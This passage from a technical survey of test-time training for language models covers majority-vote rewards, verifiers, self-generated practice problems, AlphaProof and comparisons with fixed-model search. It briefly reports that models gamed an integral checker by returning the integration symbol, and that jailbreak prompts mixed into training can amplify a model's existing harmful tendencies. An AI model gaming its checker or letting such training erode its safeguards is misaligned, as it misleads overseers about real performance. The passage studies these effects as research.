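Wrong labels therefore do lasting harm only if their errors push the weights in a common direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label and $N$ the number of questions in the batch. Let $\rho_g$ measure how closely the true gradients of different questions align with one another, and $\rho_e$ how closely the errors do. If the errors are individually as large as the true gradients, the sideways error in the update, relative to the size of the true update, is

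$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon N-1)\rho_e}{1+(N-1)\rho_g}}.$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ falls from 0.50 with 10 questions to 0.22 with 256, and keeps falling towards zero as the number of questions grows. If the errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.045$), $R$ falls only from 0.53 to 0.47 over the same range and never goes below 0.45.

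The errors from voting were about as unrelated to each other as those from a random reward. Across five models, the expected update from vote labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within the margin of error. Randomly flipping 30% of the true rewards didn't change the direction. The direction did change when the same share was flipped by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses.

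These measurements also help explain how the vote can improve during training. On held-out problems where the majority answer was wrong, it became right about three times as often as it would have with fresh sampling alone.

But the argument is weaker for test-time training than for ordinary training. Wilson and colleagues used varied batches of 256 questions, and true labels still gave better results by the end of the run. A system that makes 80 passes through 30 questions trains on the same wrong labels repeatedly, and Wilson and colleagues expect such errors to accumulate. Giving the same final answer to every question is an extreme case of errors that share a direction.

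### Random rewards and leaked benchmarks

Some of the gains might have little to do with the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

One explanation is that the benchmark had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that had not leaked, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Another explanation is that the model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which was useful, and that clipping in the training objective amplified this tendency even when rewards were random.

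Researchers dispute both accounts. Gupta and Joshi cite a reply that finds the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and reports gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The paper notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. It considers its own training data clean because none of it appears among Qwen's listed sources, which is weaker evidence than a reconstruction test.

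*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea of latent ability. It trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. One run put an instruction to solve a maths problem before the tokens, and the other used the tokens alone. The results differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently, an instruction can bring out a skill that training then strengthens, even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

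If the gains come from a latent skill rather than leaked answers, they should also appear on problems published after the model was trained. AIME 2025 took place after the Qwen2.5 models were released, so its questions can't have been in their original training data. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4% on these questions and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 8.0% to 15.2%. In *TTRL*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also gained 15 points on MATH-500, where random rewards do little for Llama models. Leaks therefore don't explain all the gains. But the AIME improvements amount to only two or three questions out of 30, and neither comparison included a run with random rewards, so the vote may not account for all of the improvement.

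### Repairs that use only the model's own samples

A contested vote is more likely than a clear one to change if the system samples again. PC-Dr.DPO, proposed in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, makes smaller updates on questions with contested votes. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The system draws 32 responses to each question and forms eight pairs, each with one response that gives the chosen answer and one that doesn't.

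If the winning answer has a share $\kappa$ of the responses, pair $i$ gets a weight of

$$w_i \propto \nu_i^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 2\kappa,$$

where $\nu_i$ measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen response in that pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take two pairs with $\nu = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.3$. In a unanimous vote their weights would approach 63% and 37%. If the winner has only a quarter of the responses, the weights are 90% and 10%. The model already orders the first pair as the label suggests, so it has little left to learn from it, and the upper limit on the size of the update is half as large.

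PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 22 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper counts 24, but in two of those every method collapsed. Its lead over TTRL on MATH500 was between 0.3 and 2.4 points. The method addresses only sampling error, so when the model confidently favours a wrong answer, $\kappa$ is high and the model is still updated at full strength.

Shafayat and colleagues tried two simpler precautions on DAPO. First, they took the labels from the original model's votes and never updated them. Training stayed stable and accuracy was about the same as with changing labels, which suggests that the corrections a changing vote can make were not essential there. Second, they trained only on the one-third of problems with the clearest votes, and saw no collapse in three passes.

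Counting votes alone cannot correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. In Wu, Tan and colleagues' *Beyond Majority Voting*, the system groups the responses by final answer, takes one from each group and summarises its reasoning. The model then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible, so an answer that appeared only once can win. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than TTRL achieved. Another paper called *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), instead weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps and reports a relative improvement of 13.1% on AIME 2025.

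Such self-checking can help only where the model judges answers better than it produces them. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's own checks improved label accuracy by up to about five points when the vote was badly split, but added almost nothing when it was moderately or very clear.

TTRL-CoCoV therefore treats questions differently according to how clear the vote is. When agreement is low, the model checks the leading candidates, and the system skips the question if none passes. When agreement is moderate or high, the method accepts the vote. When agreement is high, it also uses the question to train the model in checking answers, and gives a small bonus to correct-looking responses of unusual length to keep the model's reasoning varied. Across six benchmarks, TTRL-CoCoV beat TTRL by an average of 9.8 points on pass@1 and 18.7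 points on pass@16.

That variety may not extend to the answers themselves. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tested problems with several valid answers, where voting tends to leave the model with only one. On one measure from its MACE-Math benchmark, TTRL scored 34.4 and TTRL-CoCoV 33.8. The paper's own method scored 44.3, which was still lower than the model's score before test-time training.

### Repairs that bring in more information

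Rewording the question is an easy way to check an answer. Co-Reward (He and colleagues) takes one vote on the original question and another on a paraphrase, and rewards agreement with both. This can expose answers that depend on the wording, but not a misconception that leads the model to the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Co-Reward scored higher than TTRL in only two of the 30 comparisons that tested PC-Dr.DPO, though a rival method's developers ran those experiments.

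A verifier trained on labelled solutions to other problems adds knowledge from those solutions. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) uses such a verifier in a method called VDS-TTT. For each question, the model writes up to 16 responses and the verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scores them. If the best response scores above a threshold, usually 0.99, the system fine-tunes an adapter on it. Otherwise it skips the question.

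They also report accuracy without any training, where the verifier picks the best of the same number of responses. The table shows accuracy with 16 responses per question.

| Model and benchmark | Unadapted | Verifier's choice | VDS-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 31.8 | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME 1983–2024 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
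| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 1983–2024 | 14.5 | 22.9 | 27.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the verifier to choose answers, and the weight updates add between 0.4 and 4.7 points. Repeating the procedure raised accuracy further, but the proposed stopping rule compares accuracy between rounds, so it requires the correct answers.

VDS-TTT had mixed results against TTRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored higher on AIME 2024 (10.0% versus 3.3%, or three correct answers versus one) and AMC (38.5% versus 32.5%), but lower on MATH-500 (54.2% versus 61.8%). Moradi and colleagues report an average of 38.3% for VDS-TTT, but its three scores average 34.2%, less than two points above TTRL's average.

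A fixed verifier can become less reliable as the model changes. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, keep correcting theirs. Their critic estimates, after each token, how likely the response is to end in a correct answer. The system alternates between two steps. It updates the critic on the current model's responses to labelled DAPO problems, where it can check the answers, and then trains the model on the unlabelled target problems with the critic's scores. For a response of $T$ tokens, the advantage of token $t$ is

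$$A_t = V(x, y_{1:T}) - V(x, y_{1:t}),$$

where $V(x, y_{1:t})$ is the critic's estimate for question $x$ after $t$ tokens. If the estimate is 0.4 at some point in the response and 0.9 at the end, the token at that point has an advantage of +0.5.

When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the critic, progress levelled off after about 100 steps, while the full method kept improving. They adapted each model to the combined problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a third set, and kept AIME 2026 for testing. All the models had already been trained on DAPO with true labels.

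| Model and measure | AIME 2024: before | TTRL | TEMPO | AIME 2026: before | TTRL | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B, accuracy | 33.0 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 22.8 | 30.1 |
| OLMO3-7B, pass@8 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 42.8 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 26.3 | 29.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@8 | 53.0 | 30.0 | 61.1 | 43.7 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy | 42.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
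| Qwen3-14B, pass@8 | 69.1 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 70.0 |

After TTRL, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 (29.0%) almost equals its pass@8 (30.0%), so the model gives nearly the same answers every time. TEMPO increased accuracy much more without reducing the range of problems the model could solve.

AIME 2026 is more recent than all three models, so its questions can't have leaked into their training data. TTRL lowered accuracy on it by four to eight points. TEMPO raised accuracy by at most 3.4 points, compared with its gains of 16 to 24 points on AIME 2024. Most of TEMPO's improvement is therefore specific to the questions it adapts to. TEMPO also did worse than TTRL in one test on GPQA-Diamond, which was also held out, where Qwen3-8B scored 37.2% after TEMPO and 41.1% after TTRL.

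Zhang and colleagues show that the labelled data alone doesn't explain the gain on the target problems. When they continued ordinary training on DAPO from the same starting point, accuracy barely changed, while TEMPO gained more than 15 points. Moradi and colleagues had their verifier choose among the unadapted model's responses. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this with their critic, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires updating the model.

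Labels can also help decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, with its answers, for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to avoid the collapse.

### Forgetting and harmful prompts

Later updates can overwrite a correct answer the model had already learned. To prevent this, PC-Dr.DPO stores the responses to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote on that question produces a different answer, the system discards the new label and trains on the stored responses. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500, this safeguard raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. However, it also preserves a wrong answer if all the responses once agreed on it.

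Voting can also strengthen behaviour other than mathematical answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed AMC questions with jailbreak prompts, requests written to get round a model's safety training. Before adaptation, jailbreak prompts from one collection succeeded against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 22% of the time, and those from another succeeded 40% of the time. Both rates fell during training because the model already refused most of the requests and voting reinforced the refusals. A model that usually complies could instead come to comply more often. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) cites evidence that injected prompts amplify harmful tendencies a model already has.

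Adding jailbreak prompts to the training data also reduced the improvement in mathematics. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 8.0% to 14.8% on AMC when it trained on the AMC questions alone, but reached only between 10.7% and 13.3% when the training data included jailbreak prompts.

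## Training on practice problems made from the target

Training on attempts at the target problem teaches a model nothing if every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then the same. If nothing can check an attempt, there is no reward unless the system bases one on the model's own votes or confidence. To get around both obstacles, the system can write or look up related practice problems that the model can sometimes solve and a program can check. It trains the model on those and then returns to the target.

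A practice problem doesn't have to be equivalent to the target. The system can measure how often the model solves the practice problem, but without the target's ground-truth solution, it can't measure whether the practice helps with the target.

### When every attempt fails

Indefinite integrals are hard to find but easy to check, so they make a simple test case. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, collected university-level integrals that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could almost never solve. When they trained the model directly on ten of them, its accuracy on 100 others never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. They then generated about 500 variants of each of the ten, mostly meant to be easier. With the same settings, training on these variants raised accuracy on the 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%.

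The variants form a tree in which each integral is supposed to be simpler than the one above it. Simonds and Yoshiyama give this example of one branch, starting from the original problem:

$$\int\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx.$$

The branch also shows that a model can misjudge difficulty. The original integrand's denominator equals $(x^2+1)^2$, so the integrand cancels to $1/(x^2+1)$ and the answer is $\arctan x$. The first "easier" variant is much harder, and the second is the original problem after cancellation. Variants that are too hard waste computation but do little damage, since every attempt fails and there is nothing to reinforce. About 8% of the variants in the Llama experiment were effectively unsolvable.

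When asked only for easier versions, the model kept producing near-copies. Simonds and Yoshiyama got more variety by suggesting a few random changes each time, such as lowering an exponent, and asking for ten variants at once. They also varied the sampling randomness and told the model to think like Euler or Gauss.

The checker can test a solution to any of these integrals without a known answer. It picks five random points between −10 and 10 and compares the model's solution with a numerical integral of the function over a short interval around each point. It accepts differences of up to 1%. Early on, models got past the checker by returning the integration symbol itself, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters for such tricks.

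The Llama experiment was ordinary training, because the variants came from problems outside the test set. In test-time training, the system instead generates variants of the question it has to answer. Simonds and Yoshiyama tried this on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50% at first and 73% after training on variants of past exams. For each question it still got wrong, they generated about 800 variants, trained the model on them for 100 steps and then restored the earlier weights. This solved three or four more questions and raised the score to 90%.

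Simonds and Yoshiyama counted a question as solved if the model answered it correctly at any step. That is reasonable when a checker can also verify answers to the target question, but it means the 90% is the result of a search that includes training. The final model might score lower if it answered each question only once. Sampling 100 answers from the 73% model solved fewer questions, though 100 samples take far less compute than 100 training steps. The general preparation was also essential. When they applied the same test-time training to the original 7-billion-parameter model, it solved none of the additional questions.

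### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, uses practice problems on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that builds proofs in Lean one step at a time. The network suggests the next step and estimates how many remain, and a tree search tries the suggestions. Before deployment, the network trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language.

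If a long search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof builds a set of practice problems around it. Google's Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, analogous statements and lemmas that might be useful in a proof, imitating examples from a set of 791 problem–variant pairs. A separate program systematically changes the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. Lean rejects any variant that is not a well-formed statement. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, then serve as examples for further variants. After up to 15 rounds, the system has hundreds of thousands of variants for each theorem.

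The network then trains on the target and its variants together. It tries to prove or disprove each statement, and the search budget doubles after every failure. Lean checks the results. The network learns to reproduce the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, and the system discards failed attempts. The system stops working on the target and its variants once it has proved the target.

A variant can be false. Suppose the target is an inequality in four variables. One variant might set two of the variables equal, which makes it easier to prove. Another might reverse the inequality, which makes it false, but finding a counterexample is still useful practice. Only the checking has to be exact, and Lean provides that however loosely the variant relates to the target.

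The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors, and the budgets are averages per problem.

| Method and budget | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
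| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The full training run solved about 15 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems than the longest search (roughly 38 more of the 258) and about 17 points more of the Putnam problems, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. On average, each doubling of computation therefore added about 1.2 to 1.4 points with search and 1.5 to 1.7 with training. Search would probably have gained less per doubling beyond 12 hours, because the remaining problems were harder, so these averages probably understate training's advantage. However, the published search results stop at 12 hours.

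Hubert and colleagues got these scores by training on the variants of many targets at once, rather than training a separate model for each theorem, so practice for one theorem may have helped with another.

The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper breaks down the Olympiad results by subject. The gain was smallest in combinatorics, the system's weakest subject, where the solve rate rose from 13.5% with 12 hours of search to 20.3% with the full training run. It rose from 53.1% to 72.6% in algebra and from 61.3% to 75.7% in number theory.

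Experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training. One of these was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". Lean can check a proof only if the statement includes the answer, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. Within ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof eliminated 98% to 99% of the wrong answers on two problems, but only 7% on the hardest one.

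The AlphaProof paper and *LADDER* both use the name "test-time reinforcement learning" for training on variants of the target problem. *TTRL* uses the same name for training on majority votes, but the methods have little in common because neither AlphaProof nor *LADDER* uses votes.

### When nothing can check an attempt

Many programming tasks come without usable tests. The simplest substitute is a vote, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the system has to compare what they do. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call this functional majority voting. They run every candidate program on the same inputs, discard any that crash, and give program $i$ the score

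$$S_i = m_{i,1} + m_{i,2} + \dots + m_{i,K},$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs and $m_{i,k}$ counts the other programs that give the same output as program $i$ on input $k$. The program that agrees most with the others wins.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and 40 of 64 programs start their running maximum at zero, so they return 0 when all the numbers are negative. The test inputs are two ordinary lists and one list of negative numbers. Each faulty program agrees with the 39 other faulty programs on all three inputs and with the 24 correct programs on two, for a score of 165. Each correct program scores 149, so a faulty program wins the vote. Without the list of negative numbers, all 64 programs would tie. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* warns of the same two failures, a bug that many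 programs share and test inputs that miss the case where the programs differ.

Voting still works well for choosing an answer. On LiveCodeBench version 6, Launer and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 30.8% for a single program to 41.2% by voting. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, which is more than an ordinary user would have, but not the outputs. They then trained the model to match the vote.

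| | One program | Vote among 64 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| After training | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |

A single program from the trained model is better than one from the original model, but worse than a vote among the original model's programs. The figures in the other two columns fell in all four versions of the training that Launer and colleagues tried, though by amounts within the margin of error. They attribute this to wrong programs that agree with one another and so earn rewards. In mathematics, wrong answers usually agree less often.

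### Self-play around one problem

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, the model writes practice problems related to a single target, each with a program that produces the correct outputs, and learns by solving them. It receives no rewards on the target itself. Two earlier methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also trained models on problems the models had generated, but before deployment and to improve general ability.

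The system adds two adapters to a frozen Qwen3-8B model. One adapter, the proposer, writes problems, and the other, the solver, attempts them. An earlier version with one adapter for both jobs suffered from conflicting gradients. Each step runs as follows:

1. The proposer sees the target problem and a few earlier practice problems, with the solver's success rate on each. It drafts a new problem and a Python program that solves it.
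2. The model reads that program and writes a clean problem statement to match, along with an example and test inputs. Running the program on the inputs gives the correct outputs.
3. A filter removes problems whose program crashes, runs too long or always gives the same output.
4. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 48 problems, 16 new and 32 old. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests for that problem and 0 otherwise.
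5. GRPO updates both adapters.

As in SOAR's hindsight relabelling, the system writes a new problem statement to match the program, so the test outputs are correct by construction if the statement is accurate.

The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r = 1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|.$$

| Successes out of 8 | $s$ | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
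| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

An invalid problem gets a reward of −0.5. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds on half its attempts, which is also when GRPO gives the solver the strongest training signal. Old problems are reused only while the solver's success rate on them is between 10% and 80%.

One of the target problems is to find, for each number $A_i$ in a list, the largest possible greatest common divisor (GCD) of a group of $K$ listed numbers that includes $A_i$. In the list 4, 6, 9, 12 with $K=2$, the best partner for 4 is 12, with a GCD of 4, and the best partner for 9 is 6 or 12, with a GCD of 3. Trying every group would take far too long on a large list.

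The proposer wrote three practice problems that lead to a faster method. One is to find the largest number that divides at least $K$ elements of the list. Another is to count how many elements each possible divisor divides. In the example, 4 divides two elements, 3 divides three and 9 divides only one. The last is to find, for each $A_i$, its largest divisor that divides at least $K$ elements of the list. For 9, the divisor 9 fails because it divides only one element, so the answer is 3.

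That last problem is the target in different words, so its reference program would also solve the target. So the proposer can write the most useful practice problems only if the underlying model can already nearly solve the target.

### Results with weaker and weaker checkers

*Test-Time Self-Play* reports an experiment on 28 LiveCodeBench problems, all published after Qwen3-8B's training cutoff. Before adaptation, the model solved each problem at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time, and its average solve rate was about 27%. Each method submitted eight programs per problem. A checker filtered these programs, and the score was the share of the remaining programs that were correct.

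The experiment used seven checkers. One accepted everything, and three rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The others were the public tests (about three per problem), the private tests (about 38) and both together. Self-play training used none of them. The alternatives were plain sampling, functional majority voting, and ACE, which puts written lessons from earlier attempts in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

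Self-play had the highest average score with each of the seven checkers. Its score hardly depended on the checker, while the other methods' scores fell as the checker got weaker. With no checker, self-play raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. Plain sampling could not have caught up in that case by using more computation, because without a checker a thousand samples are no more accurate on average than eight.

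More samples make a vote more reliable, but only at finding the model's most common behaviour. That behaviour was correct on 10 of the 28 problems, where voting scored slightly higher than self-play. When the correct behaviour was the second most common, voting did much worse and fell behind self-play. When it was third or lower, voting couldn't identify it, but self-play still produced some correct programs. Practice can change which program the model writes most often, whereas voting only chooses among existing programs.

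On the nine problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts, self-play gained almost nothing. With the strongest checkers it did slightly worse than plain sampling, which could still produce a rare correct program. Self-play therefore made the model more consistent on problems it already solved fairly often, but did not help with those it rarely solved. AlphaProof and *LADDER* did solve problems on which their searches had failed, but both could check attempts at the target and started from models already trained heavily on the same kind of problem.

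The 35-point gain also applies only to 28 of the benchmark's 131 problems, selected for their intermediate difficulty. The experiment used a single model, so the 10% threshold may differ for other models.

### Practice problems from an existing collection

A system can also select practice problems from an existing collection instead of writing them. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) assembled about 265,000 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Their method uses the model's internal representations to choose the 1,000 problems that look most informative for the target, balancing relevance against variety. It then trains the model on them with GRPO. They call the selection a test-time curriculum.

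This method uses more outside information than self-play does. The target has no label, but every problem in the collection comes with a correct answer or a set of unit tests, most of which people supplied. Hübotter and colleagues therefore also trained the model on 1,000 problems drawn at random from the same collection, to separate the benefit of choosing relevant problems from the benefit of more labelled training. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off.

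| Benchmark | Before | Random problems | Chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| MATH-500 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Codeforces | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeElo | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

Training on random problems produces more than half of the gain on every benchmark and about four-fifths of it on AIME 2025. Choosing relevant problems adds the most on AIME 2024, about nine points, followed by CodeElo and Codeforces, two sets of competitive programming problems. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen problems did slightly worse than random ones on AIME 2025 and brought no gain on GPQA. The scores in both trained columns are somewhat inflated, because Hübotter and colleagues report the best point in each run, which they could identify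 only with the test answers.

Some of the improvement might come from learning the expected answer format. To estimate how much, the paper assumes that a badly formatted response is no more likely than a well-formatted one to contain correct reasoning. If a model scores 20% and formats 80% of its responses properly, its reasoning is correct at most $20/80 = 25\%$ of the time. If training raises the score to 40%, at least 15 of the 20 points gained come from better reasoning. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved substantially.

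The method also works on one problem at a time. Qwen3-8B did better with a separate curriculum for each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions than with one curriculum for all of them.

Whether curricula or majority-vote training works better depends on the model. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.2% with curricula and 52.6% with votes, but the stronger 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% with curricula and 69.5% with votes. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less to learn from a fixed collection of problems. Combining the two methods can also help, since vote training after a curriculum beat vote training alone.

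### Drifting away from the target

Unlike a fixed collection, which can run out of useful problems, a proposer can keep writing new ones, but they may drift away from the target. The self-play reward depends only on the solver's success rate. Suppose a problem asks for an item's position in a list without saying whether to count from 0 or 1. If the solver guesses each way half the time, the proposer gets the maximum reward, although the solver has nothing to learn. A clear problem on an unrelated topic can get the same reward. Only the instructions in the proposer's prompt direct it to write problems related to the target.

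The measurements in *Test-Time Self-Play* show some signs of drift. The text of the practice problems became more similar to the target's early in training, then less similar. Over the same period, the reference programs became more varied and the number of invalid problems fell, so the proposer was not simply repeating itself or losing the ability to write valid problems. Less similar problems can still be useful. Counting divisors, for example, helps with the GCD problem even though the two descriptions share few words. Most of the improvement on the targets came in the first ten of the 50 steps, and scores then stayed roughly level, so any drift did little visible harm during the run.

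The solver also outperformed the unadapted model on the practice problems, but that would happen even if the problems had become irrelevant to the target.

Systems that can check attempts at the target keep practice more closely tied to it. AlphaProof includes the target among its training problems and stops when it finds a proof. *LADDER* limits the test-time tree to two levels, because Simonds and Yoshiyama found that variants at the third level were trivial and had little to do with the original integral. *Test-Time Self-Play* suggests adding the target to the practice set whenever a checker can give a useful reward on it. Without such a checker, the system can't tell whether further practice still helps, and the experiment used a fixed 50 training steps for every problem.

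## Weight updates compared with search by a fixed model

The case for changing a model's weights during a search rests on three premises: search with a fixed model brings diminishing returns, training on attempts moves the model towards better ones, and no method that needs less compute, such as a better search procedure or a file of written notes, works as well. AlphaProof's gain over longer search and the self-play results support the first two premises but hardly test the third. If notes work as well as weight updates, a system can learn from its attempts without the compute needed for training.

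### What a fair comparison holds equal

Few experiments match everything that could affect the result.

| Held equal | What a mismatch can hide |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One method may begin with a more capable model |
| Rollouts | More attempts find more solutions by chance |
| Total computation | Weight updates, judges and note-taking cost something on top of the attempts |
| Checker calls | Scoring an attempt may cost more than writing it |
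| Information | One method may use labels, known records or a better starting solution |
| Number of runs | A lucky run can look like a better method |

Training can look better than search by a fixed model when both get the same number of attempts, yet do worse when both get the same amount of computation. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. With 100 attempts, the fixed model has a 63% chance of at least one success. Another system makes 50 attempts, trains on their scores, which doubles its success rate to 2%, and then makes 50 more. Its chance is 78%. But if the training uses as much computation as 100 attempts, the fixed model could make 200 attempts with the same total computation, which would give it an 87% chance.

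Real updates can take more computation than that. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* compared two searches on Erdős's overlap problem, using the same 8-billion-parameter model and 25,600 candidates each. The search with weight updates took $26.2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, against $4.2\times10^{18}$ for a search with fixed weights and written notes. The gap in hours was smaller, 11.7 against 4.9, probably because a graphics processor does more operations per second in training than in writing text one token at a time. A comparison at equal computation therefore also has to specify the measure used, such as operations or hours.

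AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but these results cannot replace a comparison of weight updates with search by a fixed model. A solution is relevant to that comparison only if the system's developers disclose whether the weights changed during the attempt and how far the unchanged model got.

### Does fixed-model search run out?

Search with a fixed model gains less from each further attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, attempt number $k+1$ raises the chance of success by only $p(1-p)^k$. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example with 29 school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got all of them wrong when it always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, it solved 78% of them within 8 attempts, 91% within 16, 97% within 32 and all of them within 64. The last doubling added only three points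 because almost no problems were left to solve, so this slowdown is not a reason to train the model.

The argument for training depends on search by a fixed model stalling while problems remain unsolved, as SOAR's search seemed to do on ARC. Even then, the search procedure may be the cause. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the procedure matters. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and decides which earlier attempts it builds on. The researchers took apart two harnesses, OpenEvolve's and TTT-Discover's (without its training), and rebuilt them one component at a time. The simplest version always asks the model to improve the best program found so far.

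The study ran 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem pairs, made from four models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and three problems in geometry and analysis. Within each pair, every run had the same number of rollouts, and the study used more than 3.1 million rollouts in all. It ran each harness five times and the simplest one 30 to 100 times, to show how much scores can vary by chance alone.

No harness was reliably better than the simplest one. The most promising variant started from a random earlier program 20% of the time. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 before correcting for the number of harnesses tested, and 0.68 after. The full OpenEvolve versions ranked last. That ranking weakens every comparison that uses OpenEvolve to represent fixed-model search, including several by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

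Gupta and colleagues then used early results to choose which runs to continue, without any training. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five after a quarter of a full run, two after half, and one after three-quarters, for a total equivalent to five complete runs. The average score was 85.8%, a modest gain over the 84.4% for five runs of the simplest harness and 82.5% for five runs of a harness picked at random.

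These runs had between 160 and 1,600 rollouts each, far fewer than TTT-Discover's 25,600, so they can't show where a long search would stall. They do show that a stall may reflect the particular harness used as well as the model's weights.

### What training changes in the model

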